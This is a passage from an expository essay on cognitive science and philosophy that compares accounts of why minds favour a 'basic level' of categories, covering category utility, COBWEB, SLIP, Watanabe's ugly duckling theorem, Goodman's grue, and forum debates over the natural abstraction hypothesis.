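| Summed cue validity, all features | 11 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Summed cue validity, features shared by all members | 1 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Category utility | 0.688 | 0.781 | 0.453 |

The narrow level loses because category utility divides the average gain by the number of categories. Knowing a thing's narrow category helps most in guessing its features, with an average gain of 3.625 features per thing, compared with 3.125 for the middle categories and 1.375 for the broad ones. But there are eight narrow categories and only four middle ones, so the narrow level scores 3.625/8 = 0.453 and the middle level scores 3.125/4 = 0.781. The division acts as a penalty for having more categories. A mind that could store extra categories without any added burden would have no reason to divide, and should prefer the narrow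 level. The information bottleneck, another way of making this trade-off, has an adjustable penalty for detail instead of a fixed one.

Corter and Gluck thought that languages tend to keep the categories that are best for predicting features and telling other people about them. On this view, basic-level categories have short, common names and children learn them early because the categories are useful. The names and early learning do not cause people to prefer these categories.

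They tested the formula on three of the 1976 taxonomies whose feature lists had since been published: fruit, furniture and musical instruments. All nine basic-level categories scored higher than the categories above and below them. For furniture, the average was 1.54 at the basic level and 0.84 at the subordinate level. But the superordinate category could only score zero, because the calculation included only furniture, so knowing that an item was furniture added no information.

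Corter and Gluck noticed this problem and added to each taxonomy an imaginary second superordinate category that shared no features with the first. The basic level then scored highest in five of the nine cases. These were all the furniture, guitars and pianos, but "musical instrument" scored higher than "drum", and "fruit" scored higher than apples, peaches and grapes. This comparison was somewhat biased against the basic level, since real fruit shares some features with other food. When they let the imaginary category share two features with fruit, apples and peaches scored higher than "fruit". The highest-scoring level therefore depends partly on what a thing has to be distinguished from, and it may be different for a person in an orchard than for a person in a supermarket.

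The feature lists are also less reliable than the calculations based on them. Corter and Gluck kept the 1976 assumption that narrow categories inherit every feature of the broader ones. Morris and Murphy found that people don't always think this way. Their judges agreed that washing one's hands includes using soap, but not that washing them quickly does. Morris and Murphy also warned that counting features doesn't measure information exactly, since it is hard to say whether five facts about what a thing is for carry less information than six facts about how it looks.

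### The same shed with different observers

The calculation assumed an observer who notices all 22 features. Suppose another mind can't detect two of the three features that distinguish each of the middle-level categories (chairs, lamps, hammers and saws), perhaps because they are colours it can't see. For the same objects, category utility is then 0.438 at the broad level, 0.406 at the middle level and 0.266 at the narrow level, so broad categories such as "furniture" score highest. The loss has to be fairly large to have this effect, because a mind that misses only one of the three features still gets a higher score for the middle level than for the broad one, by 0.594 to 0.563.

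An expert differs in the other direction, by knowing more about each particular thing. It takes many extra facts for the narrow level (kitchen chair) to score higher than the middle level (chair). The two levels tie when each thing has 22 private features, and the narrow level moves ahead, by 2.859 to 2.844, when each has 23. Each new private feature helps the middle level almost as much as the narrow one, because someone who knows only that a thing is a chair has an even chance of guessing a feature that one of the two chairs has. One more private feature per thing therefore raises the narrow score by 7/64 and the middle score by 6/64.

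Category utility can explain how minds with different senses come to favour different levels of the same taxonomy. It is much less convincing as an account of expertise, because it is hard to believe that anyone needs to know 23 facts unique to every breed of dog before "terrier" becomes as natural as "dog".

### Building categories with COBWEB

In these calculations the categories were already there, and the formula only had to choose among them. Doug Fisher's program COBWEB, from 1987, uses category utility to build a taxonomy from scratch, with no teacher and no names. It takes in objects one at a time and passes each one down a tree of categories. At every branch it can do four things:

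- put the object into an existing category;
- start a new category for it;
- merge two categories and put the object into the result;
- split a category and move its subcategories up a level.

COBWEB chooses the option that gives the highest average category utility for the categories at that branch. Merging and splitting let it correct an early mistake, such as putting the first two chairs in separate categories because it had not yet seen a lamp.

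If COBWEB found the best first division of the things in the shed, it would put chairs, lamps, hammers and saws directly under the top of the tree, because these four middle categories have a higher average than furniture and tools. In this sense the program would have a basic level without human help. But it considers only one step at a time, so it might not find the best division.

A program can also have a good taxonomy without favouring any level of it. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) built a version of COBWEB that replaces category utility with a closely related measure, the mutual information between categories and features. To predict an object's missing feature, this version averages the predictions of up to 100 categories from all over the tree, giving more weight to those that fit the object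 better. In one test it learned to sort descriptions of imaginary people into two clubs. Like those of human participants, its most confident classifications were of the most typical member of each club, although neither was in its training data. The study tested how people learn categories rather than which level they prefer, but the program shows that a system can make humanlike predictions from a taxonomy while using several of its levels at once.

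### Testing the formulas on imaginary tools

With real chairs and dogs, the effect of features is hard to separate from the effect of familiar words. Murphy and Edward Smith avoided this problem in 1982 by teaching people names for 16 drawings of imaginary tools. The two broad categories were tools for pounding and tools for cutting. Each contained two middle categories that differed in the shapes of their parts, and each middle category contained two narrow categories that differed in a smaller detail, such as the type of handle. Participants then saw a drawing with a name and said whether they matched. Correct "yes" answers took 678 milliseconds for middle names, 723 for narrow names and 879 for broad ones. Nobody had heard the names before the experiment, so the arrangement of features was enough to produce a favoured level.

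This result became a standard test for rival formulas. In 1983 Gregory Jones proposed multiplying cue validity by category validity, because cue validity favours broad categories and category validity favours narrow ones. For each feature, the category with the highest product gets a point. In the shed, "furniture" gets one point for the general furniture feature, "chair" gets three for the chair features, and "kitchen chair" gets one for its own feature. By this measure, "chair" is the basic level.

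Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns proposed another model, meant to predict how quickly people can check that a thing belongs to a category. They began with an ideal observer who always tests the fewest features necessary. *Debunking the Basic Level* (Gosselin and Schyns, 1997) then makes this observer's attention slip half the time and land on a random feature. A slip does no harm if that feature is useful, which is more likely when a category has several distinctive features. Gosselin and Schyns later named the model SLIP, for Strategy Length and Internal Practicability, and published it in full in 2001.

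Gosselin and Schyns counted one private feature for each broad category of tools, three for each middle category and one for each narrow category. This gives the tools the same structure as the things in the shed. Any of three features out of the 22 confirms that a tool belongs to a middle category. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability ½ + ½ × 3/22, or 0.568, and the observer needs 1.76 attempts on average. Only one feature confirms that a tool belongs to a broad or narrow category, so the average rises to 1.91.

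| Measure | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time (milliseconds) | 879 | 678 | 723 |
| Category utility, calculated by Corter and Gluck | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Jones's score, calculated by Corter and Gluck | 8.67 | 5.67 | 3.67 |
| Category utility, with Gosselin and Schyns's features | 0.688 | 0.781 | 0.453 |
| Jones's score, with Gosselin and Schyns's features | 1 | 3 | 1 |
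| SLIP, average number of attempts | 1.91 | 1.76 | 1.91 |

Category utility and SLIP both pick the middle level, but Jones's score picks it in only one of its two rows. Most of the difference between those rows comes from how the two teams applied the score. Corter and Gluck looked at one chain of categories at a time, such as one kind of hammer, hammers, and pounding tools. No hammer has a feature that occurs only on the other kind of pounding tool, so in this chain the broad category gets the point for that feature. Gosselin and Schyns compared all the categories in the taxonomy and gave the point to the other kind of tool. Gosselin and Schyns's method seems fairer, since Corter and Gluck's rewards a broad category for features that most of its members lack.

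None of the formulas explains why the broad names were so much slower than the narrow ones, and category utility even ranks the broad level slightly higher. The broad names were probably slower because the broad categories differed only in what the tools were for. People can see a handle in a drawing, but they have to work out or remember that the tool is for pounding. The formulas don't account for this extra step because they treat a tool's use like any other feature.

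The basic level evidently depends on where the distinctive features fall in a taxonomy, and it need not be the middle level. In another of Murphy and Smith's experiments, the broad categories were just large and small tools, and the distinctive handles, shafts and heads belonged to the narrow categories. People were fastest at the narrow level and slowest at the middle one. In 1983, the psychologists Hoffmann and Ziessler made three taxonomies of eight drawings. They arranged the outlines, inner symbols and bottom edges of the drawings so that the top level was basic in the first taxonomy, the middle level in the second and the bottom level in the third. Category utility scored the basic level highest in the second and third taxonomies, but in the first the top and middle levels tied for the highest score.

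Gosselin and Schyns compared the three formulas on eight published experiments, each with three levels, and counted how many levels each formula ranked correctly from fastest to slowest. SLIP and Jones's score each got 20 of the 24 right, while category utility got 12. Much of the gap comes from the order of the two slower levels, which category utility was not meant to predict. In the six experiments with artificial objects, it picked the fastest level five times. Its more serious failure was with dog and bird experts, who were about as fast at the narrow level as at the middle one. They had listed about ten new features at each of these levels, and Gosselin and Schyns calculated that category utility would need at least 29 more at the narrow level to fit the result. Jones's score compares only the number of distinctive features at each level, so it correctly predicts a tie.

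### When one feature is not enough

All eight experiments used categories that a single feature could identify, but many everyday categories require more than one. To find a pink Porsche in a car park that also contains a pink Toyota and a lime-green Porsche, one has to check both colour and shape. SLIP predicts that such categories take longer to identify, whatever their level. In *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance*, Gosselin and Schyns (2000) tested this with chains of simple three-dimensional shapes that they sorted into categories at two levels.

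In their first experiment, one group learned a taxonomy in which one shape identified each high-level category, but identifying a low-level category required two. This group took 896 milliseconds to respond at the high level and 1,256 at the low level. The other group learned the reverse arrangement and took 1,240 milliseconds at the high level and 948 at the low level. Category utility predicted faster responses at the high level for both groups, so it was wrong about the second group.

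Their third experiment included a result that no formula based only on the presence of features could predict. For two groups, each high-level category again required two shapes and each low-level category required one. For the first group, the shape that identified the low-level category was always at the end of the chain, and people responded faster at the low level (920 milliseconds, against 1,058 at the high level). For the second group, the same shape could appear in any of four positions, so people had to search for it, and they responded faster at the high level (775 milliseconds, against 928 at the low level). The categories had the same features for both groups, so category utility gave them the same scores.

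Across the three experiments, SLIP predicted the pattern of reaction times in all seven conditions, Jones's score in five and category utility in four. This is good evidence that the number of necessary tests and the difficulty of each one affect how quickly people can check a category. It is weaker evidence about why people have a basic level, because people don't learn everyday categories such as dogs the way participants learned these. Participants had memorised a definition for each category and could look at the definitions again before each drawing. SLIP also starts with a list of the features that define each category, and does not explain why a mind would form these categories or notice these features.

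### The ugly duckling theorem

We can't get a useful list of features from the objects alone just by including every feature they have. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that if every feature counts equally, every pair of different objects is equally similar. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to an ordinary duckling as two ordinary ducklings are to each other.

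An example with three birds shows how this works. Anna is yellow with a short neck, Bella is yellow with a long neck, and Clara is grey with a long neck. Anna and Bella are both yellow, and Bella and Clara both have long necks, but Anna and Clara seem to have nothing in common. However, we can combine colour and neck length into further properties, for example by calling a bird "matched" if it is either yellow with a short neck or grey with a long one. Anna and Clara are both matched, and Bella is not.

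Any property is true of none, some or all of the three birds. There are eight possible combinations, so if properties true of the same birds count as one, there are exactly eight properties.

| Property | Anna | Bella | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow or grey | yes | yes | yes |
| Yellow | yes | yes | no |
| Long-necked | no | yes | yes |
| Matched | yes | no | yes |
| Short-necked | yes | no | no |
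| Yellow and long-necked | no | yes | no |
| Grey | no | no | yes |
| Both yellow and grey | no | no | no |

Each pair of birds has exactly two properties in common, the one in the first row and one other, so Anna is no more similar to Bella than to Clara. The same proof works for larger collections. With n distinguishable objects there are 2ⁿ properties, one for every possible selection of objects. For any two objects, a quarter of these selections include both, so every pair has the same number of properties in common.

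Whether "matched" is a real feature or an artificial combination of colour and neck length depends on which features one starts with. Suppose a creature has one organ that detects whether a bird is yellow and another that detects whether it is matched. For this creature, "short-necked" is the artificial combination, meaning either yellow and matched, or grey and unmatched. Describing a bird by its colour and neck length gives the same information as describing it by its colour and whether it is matched, and logic gives no reason to prefer either description.

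Category utility also fails if every property is counted. The eight things in the shed have 2⁸ = 256 properties, and each thing has 128 of them. For any pair, 64 properties are true of both things and 128 of only one, so the squared probabilities add up to 64 + 128/4 = 96. The sum is 128 for a single thing, 80 for any four things and 72 for all eight. Category utility is therefore (80 − 72)/2 = 4 for every group of four, (96 − 72)/4 = 6 for every pair, and (128 − 72)/8 = 7 for every single thing. A kitchen chair and a saw score the same as two chairs, and the formula favours the level at which each thing is in a category of its own.

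Watanabe's theorem allows that some categories are better than others, but it shows that counting shared properties cannot identify them unless some properties are given more weight. Someone who thinks that the world sets the basic level can reply that the world also supplies these weights. Genes may make a duckling yellow or lengthen its neck, but probably no gene makes its colour and neck "match", so a mind that wants to predict how ducklings turn out should ignore whether they match. This is a good reply for the strangest properties on the list, but it leaves many ordinary ones, such as a duckling's smell, temperature, call and ultraviolet pattern. All of these have causes, and no animal pays equal attention to all of them.

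Corter and Gluck acknowledged that their formula treats all features as equally noticeable, and wrote that it would be easy to add weights. The example of the mind that could not see most of what distinguishes a chair already uses weights, with eight of the 22 features set to zero. Choosing the weights, however, requires facts about the observer's senses and needs, or about what causes the features, which a list of objects and their features does not contain.

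## The view that the perceiver sets the basic level

A list of features doesn't include how much weight each feature should get, and the obvious source of those weights is the mind that does the sorting. Human eyes, hands and habits may be why people treat "chair" and "dog" as basic. If so, a creature with different senses and a different way of life might have a different basic level, or none.

### Rosch's second thoughts

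Two years after the 1976 paper, Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, moved some way towards this view. She wrote that her theory was about the perceived world and not "a metaphysical world without a knower". When she planned the experiments, she had thought of features as belonging to the world itself, so that any creature able to perceive wings and feathers would find them together. But when she looked again at what the students had written, three kinds of feature troubled her:

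- "Seat", on the list for chair, seems to mean nothing to someone who doesn't already know that the object is a chair.
- "Large", for a piano, is true only if one has already classed pianos as furniture. Next to a building, a piano is small.
- "You eat on it", on the list for table, makes sense only to someone who knows about people and what they do.

This is a problem for any attempt to derive categories from features, including Corter and Gluck's calculations, which used the 1976 lists. If people think of some features only after they have the categories, we should expect the categories to score well. Rosch suspected that people tend to define features in ways that make their categories look as distinct as possible. Even treating a bird's wings as a separate part might depend partly on already having a category of birds. But she still thought the world's structure mattered. Wings occur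 with feathers however people came to pick them out, and she expected a set of categories to change if it came to fit the world badly.

Rosch also tied the basic level to what people are doing. She argued that it suits most of the situations in which people meet an object, though a man choosing a chair in a furniture shop has to think about particular sorts of chair. When an experimenter doesn't give people a situation, she said, they imagine a normal one. To study such situations, she had seminar students list the events of their day. They listed events like making coffee and taking a shower, and never anything as small as picking up the toothpaste. The names of these events went best with broad nouns, as in getting dressed in clothes, but the steps within them called for basic-level nouns, as in putting on pants, a sweater and shoes.

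The basic level might therefore depend on how finely people divide up their daily routines. The evidence for this is thin. The students knew what the study was about, and Rosch herself compared it to a pilot study.

### Parts and their uses

In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) argue that parts, such as "seat", are responsible for the basic level. They separated parts from other features in the 1976 feature lists for six taxonomies. For a saw, "handle", "teeth" and "blade" counted as parts, while "sharp" and "cuts" did not. For living things they used newer lists, with "plant" and "animal" as the broad categories and tree, flower, bird and fish at the middle level. The table gives the percentage of features that were parts, in the lists as students wrote them and after judges had corrected them.

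| Lists | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, as written | 38% | 66% | 58% |
| Objects, corrected | 20% | 64% | 60% |
| Living things, as written | 25% | 70% | 46% |
| Living things, corrected | 40% | 52% | 38% |

In every row, parts are a minority of the features at the broad level and a majority at the middle level. Students also listed parts earlier at the middle level. For tree, flower, bird and fish, 71% of the parts came in the first half of a student's list, compared with about half at the other levels. But the result for living things depends on counting only parts. When Tversky and Hemenway included the other features, the rise from "plant" to "tree" was too unclear to establish a basic level.

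Parts also distinguish basic-level categories from one another and are common to the kinds within each one. In feature lists for 20 kinds of vehicle, a typical part belonged to three kinds, and a typical feature of any other sort belonged to six. In lists for ten kinds of table, a typical part belonged to nine kinds and a typical feature of any other sort to only two. Among the eight sets of narrow categories, only kinds of tree did not share their parts more widely than their other features.

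Tversky and Hemenway propose that parts connect how a thing looks with what people do with it. The arrangement of parts largely determines an object's shape, and people usually act on one part at a time, gripping a screwdriver by its handle or sitting on the seat of a chair. Things with the same parts therefore look alike and require the same movements, so people have a reason to give them the same name. This would explain why such different tests in 1976 picked out the same level. It would also mean that the tests should not pick out the same level when no level has especially prominent parts.

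However, students listed fewer parts for "desk lamp" than for "lamp", although a desk lamp has all the parts of a lamp. Tversky and Hemenway thought that people mention whatever distinguishes a thing from the likely alternatives. A trunk distinguishes a tree from a bush, but needles are more useful for distinguishing a pine from other trees. The lists therefore partly record what people think is worth telling someone else, and not just which parts a thing has.

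The parts that people list are also on a human scale. Students listed seats, wheels and engines, not molecules or cells. A handle is usually a thickness that a hand can grip. This supports the view that the perceiver matters, but more for chairs than for animals. As Tversky and Hemenway pointed out, an elephant's legs and trunk have different functions for the elephant, whether or not people use them.

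### Other bodies

In *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), the linguist George Lakoff generalized the argument that the perceiver sets the basic level. He argued that the level depends on three human abilities: gestalt perception (taking in a thing's overall shape at once), motor programs (the practised sequences of movement with which people use things), and the ability to form mental images. All three fit the 1976 results, in which people could picture a chair and agreed on how to use one, but could not picture furniture in general or agree on how to use it. On Lakoff's account, "chair" is basic because of how people interact with chairs.

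We can roughly work out what this view predicts for a creature one centimetre tall, with eyes and hands in proportion. The seat of a chair would be about 45 times the creature's height, which for a person would be a building of about 25 storeys. The creature could see the whole chair only from across the room. Up close, it would find a post to climb, as it would with a table leg or a broom handle. It might well have a category of posts as convenient as "chair" is for people, but posts are parts of furniture and of many other things, not a broader or narrower kind of furniture. A change of size can therefore change what counts as a single thing, before any question about levels arises.

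To a giant 170 metres tall, a chair would seem a few millimetres high, too small to sit on and hard to tell from a stool or a small table. The giant might never need a narrower category than "furniture". An oak would seem about the size of a houseplant, and the giant could see it whole and pull it up with one hand. It would probably have a category of trees, but it would miss the shapes of the leaves and might not care which trees were oaks.

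A creature that perceived by sonar might share many of people's basic-level categories, because echoes carry information about shape and most of these categories differ in shape. It could tell chairs from lamps and apples from bananas. It could not distinguish colours, though, and in the 1976 lists being purple was the only feature that set Concord grapes apart from other grapes. The creature would therefore have less reason to go below the basic level, and might not share people's narrower categories.

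Smell would make a bigger difference, because a scent has no outline or arrangement of parts. It can reveal who has been sitting on a chair more easily than it reveals that the object is a chair. A creature with a dog's nose and jaws could tell one person's slipper from another's by smell, but it would pick up slippers, sticks and rolled newspapers in the same way. People see, handle and picture things at about the same scale, so Lakoff's three abilities all favour the same level. This creature's senses and movements would favour different categories, so it might have no level that came first in every test.

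These predictions follow from Lakoff's account, but the evidence for that account came from people with similar bodies, living among objects made to fit them. For these people, the body and the way features cluster in the world would both make "chair" basic, so the evidence can't show which is responsible.

### Grue, gricular and alien languages

A mind could also divide things at the same level as people do but put the boundaries in different places. Philosophers have paid more attention to this possibility, and in arguing about it they mostly don't address the question of a preferred level.

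The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past experience seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two disagree about an emerald that someone first digs up in 2101. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but so would the definition of "green" in a language that started with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", which covers blue things examined before 2100 and green things not examined by then. As with the "matched" ducklings, logic doesn't settle which word is the artificial one. Goodman's own answer was that people have a long record of successful predictions using "green" but not "grue".

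Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, looked for the answer in what he called an "innate flair" for natural kinds. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The animal cannot have learned all of its standards of similarity, because it needs some standard to learn anything. If all stimuli seemed equally similar, the animal could not tell which new situations called for the response it had learned.

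This is a strong argument that any mind that learns must start with some bias, but weaker evidence that different minds start with the same one. It also concerns the boundaries of categories more than their levels. An order of similarity is enough to tell that a pink ellipse is more like a red circle than a blue triangle is, but a preferred level also depends on how far a mind extends a category before starting a new one. Two animals could agree on the order even if one limited the category to red circles and the other extended it to everything rounded.

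Hirsch, in *Dividing reality*, asked what exactly would be wrong with a language that divided things up in a way people find absurd. *Practically Strange* (1996), a review of the book, describes one of his inventions, a language with no word for "green" and none for "circular". In their place it has three others:

- "gricular", for anything that is green or circular;
- "grincular", for anything that is green or not circular;
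- "ngricular", for anything that is circular or not green.

Its speakers can still say everything that English speakers can, so the language isn't defective in the sense of leaving facts out. A thing that is both gricular and grincular must be green, since it can't be both circular and not circular. Likewise, a thing that is both gricular and ngricular must be circular.

Hirsch criticised several other explanations of what is wrong with this language, including that words ought to match objective natural kinds and that ordinary words are more practical. Lettuces and coins are both gricular, so someone who learns only that a thing is gricular can predict very little about it. It also takes two words to say that a lettuce is green. But, as with the ducklings, this is a burden only for creatures that notice green things directly. Neither complaint concerns levels, since speakers of this language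 could have broad and narrow categories and favour one of them.

The philosopher Matti Eklund considers languages that differ from ours even more. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) calls a language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of linguistic resource, such as other types of word or other ways of combining them, and not just new words. A review of his book *Alien Structure*, published under the same title, retells his story of an explorer who meets people whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. They learn the explorer's language, but find it incredible that reality could contain what its sentences need to be true. Eklund thinks such languages are possible, because it would be a miracle if familiar languages happened to include every kind of linguistic resource. His *AI and Alien Languages* also considers AI systems as language users that could be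 very different from us.

Hirsch's speakers could take Rosch's picture-naming test, though their answers would be odd. Eklund's speakers might have nothing that corresponded to naming a picture, so the test, which gave the most one-sided results in 1976, could not be given to them. They might still sort objects or recognise some faster than others. Their language would be evidence about how they describe the world, but it would not be enough to show whether they had a basic level.

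### A dispute about natural abstractions

A similar disagreement has arisen over Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind would come to use the same compact summaries of the world. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that when two systems share categories, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. They need similar senses, surroundings, goals, and limits on memory and processing. A system with a black-and-white camera, for example, won't form a category of blue things. The essay warns that if the hypothesis has to assume all of these similarities, it comes close to claiming only that identical minds will have identical categories.

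The essay illustrates the last two conditions with a game on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. A player can move around the board and change the colour of any square. In one version, the player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. A program that had to be short would do better to use two categories, "top half" and "bottom half". In another version, the player scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle, so a short program would use "rim" and "middle".

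Changing the program's memory limit changes how finely it divides the board, which is like changing its preferred level, while changing its goal moves the boundary but keeps the number of categories at two. The two goals lead to completely unrelated divisions. The middle contains 16 of the 36 squares and 8 of the 18 in the top half, which is the same proportion, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help in guessing whether it is in the middle. But the squares differ only in position and a randomly chosen colour, with nothing like the bundles of features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the boundary depends on the goal to an unusual degree.

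Defenders of the hypothesis replied on the forum. The first fully accepted only one of the four conditions, that the systems must live in mostly the same environment. This defender argued that different senses delay agreement, but that capable minds overcome the delay. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts. The defender also allowed limits and goals to differ, as long as they push each system towards general abilities and the system acquires them. Finding that capable systems with different goals failed to converge would be a standard way of refuting the hypothesis.

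The same defender explained why a capable mind should converge on the natural abstractions. It could in principle do without them, for instance by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. It could also use categories that don't fit the world, but then it would make mistakes. To reason correctly with little computation, it has to use the natural abstractions. Weaker minds use only some of them, and their senses and goals influence which ones.

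One commenter put both players on the same board, where each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. Another objected to the essay's claim that a deaf and blind person would form different abstractions. Helen Keller learned to speak through her other senses, and deaf and blind people can use the same concepts as everyone else. This is a good objection to the idea that each sense brings its own set of categories, but it doesn't show that a bat would end up with human concepts, because Keller had human hands and human teachers.

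The essay's author found it frustrating that people readily agreed that many systems don't share abstractions but didn't count this against the hypothesis. People can understand a honeybee's dance, for example, only because some of them wanted to and studied it for years. The defenders' best answer is that their claim is about highly capable minds. This narrows the disagreement, because both sides expect an ordinary mind's senses and goals to affect which categories it uses. Even a mind that could use every natural abstraction might reach some of them sooner than others. People now understand infrared light, for example, but nobody's first word for a dog describes the heat it gives off.

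### What natural selection can explain

If standards of similarity are innate, we need to explain why they work so well in a world that did not have to suit them. Quine explained it by natural selection. He wrote that creatures that are always wrong in their predictions have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". An animal that grouped poisonous berries with the edible berries least like them would leave few descendants. *Evolution Quotes* (2012), a blog post that reprints part of Quine's essay, accepts roughly this account, though its author adds in a comment that people inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity rather than the standards themselves.

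This answer makes it likely that any evolved animal's standards fit some real regularities, which narrows the range of minds we should expect to meet. It can't rule out every strange category, because selection acts only on predictions that have already succeeded or failed. An animal that classed things as grue would so far have done exactly as well as one that classed them as green, and its predictions would start to fail only in 2100. Selection has had no chance to remove such an animal, so something else must explain why none seems to exist. Perhaps an eye that detects green is simpler to build than one that also tracks the date.

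Selection also favors predictions according to how useful they are to the animal. A mouse that runs from every rustle in the grass is usually wrong that there is a cat, but it loses only a few seconds each time, and it would die if it missed a real one. A very broad category of dangerous noises can therefore survive even though it predicts cats badly. An owl has more use for telling the rustle of a mouse from the rustle of a leaf, so selection favors grouping the same sounds differently in the two animals.

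The argument is least informative about the preferred level. An oak can correctly be called either a tree or an oak. Selection could favour the more specific category only if the extra detail were useful enough to justify the effort of learning and remembering it, and that depends on how the creature lives, for example whether it eats acorns. Chairs raise a further difficulty. They are too recent for selection to have given people a special sense of similarity for them, so people must be using standards that evolved for other things.

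Quine thought people are born with some standards of similarity and acquire others as they grow up. Science eventually supplies one based on theory rather than appearance, by which a whale is more like a cow than like a shark. Creatures with different bodies have the best chance of agreeing on this kind of standard. Biologists who navigated by sonar could discover that whales are mammals, and might well have their own version of the periodic table. But a scientific standard doesn't have to replace the older ones. A human zoologist who knows how boxers are classified among mammals will still see the boxer on the lawn as a dog.

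## The view that similar circumstances produce similar categories

A third view falls between the view that the world sets the basic level and the view that the perceiver does. It holds that minds share categories to the extent that they live among similar things and have similar senses, goals and memory limits. Two very different minds could both have the category "chair" if they dealt with chairs in the same way, and two closely related minds might not both have it.

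### Sharks, dolphins and squid

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post by Jan Kulveit (May 2026), compares learning to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved nearly the same shape because it suits fast swimming. Kulveit, who researches AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, thinks that learners of different designs likewise arrive at the same categories when they learn from similar data under similar pressures and the problem has only a few good solutions.

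The comparison also shows how agreement can fail. The shark's shape depends on a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same sea but look nothing like sharks. A category could likewise depend on an earlier feature of the learner, and a mind without that feature might solve the same problem differently.

The most widespread pressure Kulveit lists is the need to compress, since computation uses physical resources and no mind can record everything. A gear's angle can stand in for its atoms, and an apple's position and momentum are enough for many purposes. Kulveit therefore expects almost any mind that models the physical world to have something like the concept of an object. His other predictions for visiting aliens depend on how much of the human environment the aliens share.

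| What the aliens share with people | What Kulveit expects them to have |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, cause and effect |
| Also a similar size and similar surroundings | Solid objects, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles |
| Also a study of Earth, or training on human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

He adds that creatures relying on sonar or smell would learn different categories from creatures relying on sight. Apples and chairs, both standard examples of basic-level categories, appear only in the last row. On this account, aliens would share these categories only after fairly close contact with human life. Even then the agreement might be shallow, like that between people and an image classifier, which can mislabel an apple as a toaster after a change that people barely notice.

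Kulveit offers this view as a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis. If similar learners converge, the cause may be the world or their similarity, and the convergence alone doesn't show which. One commenter on the post replied that the important pressures are close to universal, since every mind needs good predictions and has limited time and memory. If minds need to share nothing more than that, practically all minds are in similar circumstances, and this view becomes the natural abstraction hypothesis.

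The reply is probably right that these pressures are nearly universal, but their strength varies because minds differ in how much they can store and how much the details matter to them. Even minds with the same good categories available could therefore favour different levels of generality.

### Anderson's rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson had worked out a precise version of this idea by 1991. His method, called rational analysis, was to specify a mind's goal and environment, calculate the best way to behave, and compare the result with what people do. He took the goal of categorisation to be predicting unobserved features, such as whether an unfamiliar dog bites.

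In Anderson's model, things arrive one at a time, and the learner either adds each to an existing category or starts a new one. The choice depends partly on how well the thing's features match those of earlier members. It also depends on a number c, the probability that any two things belong to the same category. If the learner has seen n things, and nₖ of them are in category k, then before it looks at the next one

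P(category k) = c·nₖ / (1 − c + c·n)

P(new category) = (1 − c) / (1 − c + c·n)

We can apply this to the shed from the earlier calculations, which holds two chairs, two lamps, two hammers and two saws. Suppose the learner treats each of the 22 features as present or absent and has no initial expectation either way. The middle level (chairs, lamps, hammers and saws) is then the most probable of the three groupings when c is between about 0.007 and 0.23. With a higher c, the learner should group the objects into furniture and tools, and with a lower c it should keep every object separate.

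The level therefore depends on c, a number meant to describe the learner's surroundings. A creature that lives among many examples of a few kinds should start with a high c, and one that lives among a wide variety of things should start with a low one. But it's unclear how to measure c for a living room or a bat's cave without first deciding what the categories are, and setting c to whatever value reproduces "chair" doesn't explain why people favour that category.

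### A vocabulary as a compromise

Someone who communicates has a further constraint, because names also have to work for the listener. A language with one word for everything would be easy to learn and useless, while a language with a name for every object would be precise and impossible to remember. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, describe the compromise with the information bottleneck. A speaker has a thing in mind, M, and says a word, W, from which the listener tries to work out the thing's features, U. An efficient vocabulary makes the following quantity as small as possible:

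F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, or how much of the speaker's meaning the words encode. The second is its accuracy, or how much the listener can learn about the features from the words. β sets how much added complexity is acceptable for each added bit of accuracy.

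Suppose people mention all eight things in the shed equally often. Two words that divide the things into equal halves have a complexity of 1 bit, four words have 2 bits and eight words have 3. To calculate accuracy, we can treat each thing as an even mixture of its five features. Hearing "furniture" doubles the probability of every feature that furniture has, which gives the listener 1 bit. Hearing "chair" doubles the probability of the general furniture feature and quadruples the probability of the other four, which gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 bits. "Kitchen chair" raises this only to 2 bits.

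| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Best of the four when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | below 1 |
| Furniture, tool | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1.25 |
| Chair, lamp, hammer, saw | 2 | 1.8 | 1.25 to 5 |
| A name for each thing | 3 | 2 | above 5 |

The middle vocabulary is best over a wide range of β, because the step from "furniture" to "chair" adds 0.8 bits of accuracy and the next step adds only 0.2. Rosch and colleagues found the same pattern in their lists of features. But speakers should stop at "furniture" if their β is low enough, and give every chair its own name if it is high enough.

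### Colours, containers and animals

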